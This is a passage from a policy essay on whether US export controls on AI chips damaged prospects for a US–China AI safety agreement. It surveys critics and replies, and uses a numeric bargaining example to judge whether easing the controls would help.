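Some people who worry about AI think their own community made a strategic mistake by taking up the competition with China. Some of the early warnings came from colleagues who later changed sides. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it encourages developers to neglect safety and makes cooperation harder. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* quotes Amodei himself as saying in 2017 that a US–China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

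According to the Cairo Review's essay, researchers interested in AI safety had identified compute as something governments could control, at first to keep dangerous AI away from anyone who might misuse it. In 2021 and 2022 their focus narrowed to China. Some moved from CSET, a Washington research centre with funding from donors close to the safety community, into the Biden administration, where they worked on the export controls. On this account, controlling compute began as a safety measure but became a way to stay ahead of China, and nobody properly considered how China would respond.

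The critics also doubt that China was racing in the first place. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) found little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build superintelligence when Americans began to say that it was. But the claim was useful to companies that wanted to avoid regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the investor Marc Andreessen argued against safety rules by saying that the greatest risk of AI was a Chinese victory. If this account is right, the hawkish turn also made it harder to slow down American companies, which a pacing agreement would have to do. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, compares Anthropic's view of China to religious dogma, held regardless of contrary evidence.

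Katzke and Futerman make the strategic version of the case in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They accept, for the sake of argument, the hawks' belief that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that a rival would then have reason to attack before the leader finished, and that a leader in a hurry would be more likely to lose control of the system. Because both countries would do better to hold back, they call the problem a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side gains by racing whatever the other does, and only enforcement can change that. Hostile acts are especially damaging in a trust dilemma because they destroy the expectation that makes both sides willing to hold back.

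McGuire's underlying disagreement with the critics is about what Chinese leaders want. He believes they would rather win than be safe, in which case reassuring them would only help them win. But if they mainly fear an American victory, pressure confirms that fear and reassurance might work.

In *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"*, another critic, Zilan Qian, argues that calling the controls AI safety leads people in China to distrust everything else called AI safety. She describes American researchers who assume that a Chinese colleague will gladly help with work on the controls.

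*Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply to Qian, accepts most of her examples but not her conclusion. It argues that risk is lower when fewer countries have powerful AI, even though the controls also create winners and losers, and the losers can't be expected to welcome them. It grants that containment makes engagement somewhat harder, but says both can continue if different people do them. RAND can work on export controls while organisations such as METR and Concordia talk to Chinese labs. Some of that engagement, for instance on companies' safety frameworks, has succeeded while the controls were in force. Chinese companies and officials also have their own reasons to avoid a disaster.

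Some evidence supports the reply. The Cairo Review's essay says that American policy has blocked an international safety regime, but it also describes a closed meeting in Paris in February 2025, more than two years after the first chip controls, at which China presented a new network of organisations working on AI safety. The controls evidently did not stop Chinese researchers from working on safety or wanting to meet foreigners who do. But research contacts are much less than a treaty, and the roles are not separate when one company's chief executive argues for both the slowdown and the controls in the same essay.

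### Is the damage already done?

The policy worker in the 2026 exchange replied instead that the controls have already done their diplomatic damage and that easing them now would not repair it. If so, even a critic who thinks imposing the controls in 2022 was a mistake should want to keep them.

Suppose, in the worked example, that China's resentment lowers the value of an agreement to China by 25, so that the room for a deal is 15. If 20 of the 25 would remain after Washington lifted the controls, lifting them would reduce the room to 10. If only 5 would remain, lifting them would increase it to 25. Lifting the controls therefore increases the room for a deal only if it removes more than 10 of the resentment.

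Two pieces of evidence suggest that much of China's hardening would remain if the US eased its controls. The protectionism that Steinberg and Tan found in the summer of 2019 persisted in 2021. After Washington allowed H200 sales in January 2026, Chinese customs blocked the chips. The Chinese press was no friendlier to American proposals that September than before.

The H200 was a poor test of goodwill, however, because Washington wanted a cut of the sales and never presented them as part of an effort to cooperate on AI. The experiment by Cebul and colleagues suggests that a record of kept promises matters, but one profitable exception to a policy of denial does little to establish such a record. Beijing might react differently to relief from the controls that lasted several years and came with American restraint. *alesziegler*'s doubts about the case against the H200 sales show that some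 people concerned about AI would ease the controls whether or not Beijing responded.

The reply also applies only to the controls that already exist. Each further restriction could add new resentment, and protectionism in China jumped when Trump escalated, not while he kept old tariffs in place. In the example, suppose a new rule lowers China's fallback by 5 and raises the American one by 2. This adds 3 to the room for a deal, so the rule makes an agreement harder if it also makes yielding worse for China by more than 3. Maximum pressure would require many such rules, each with a similarly small margin.
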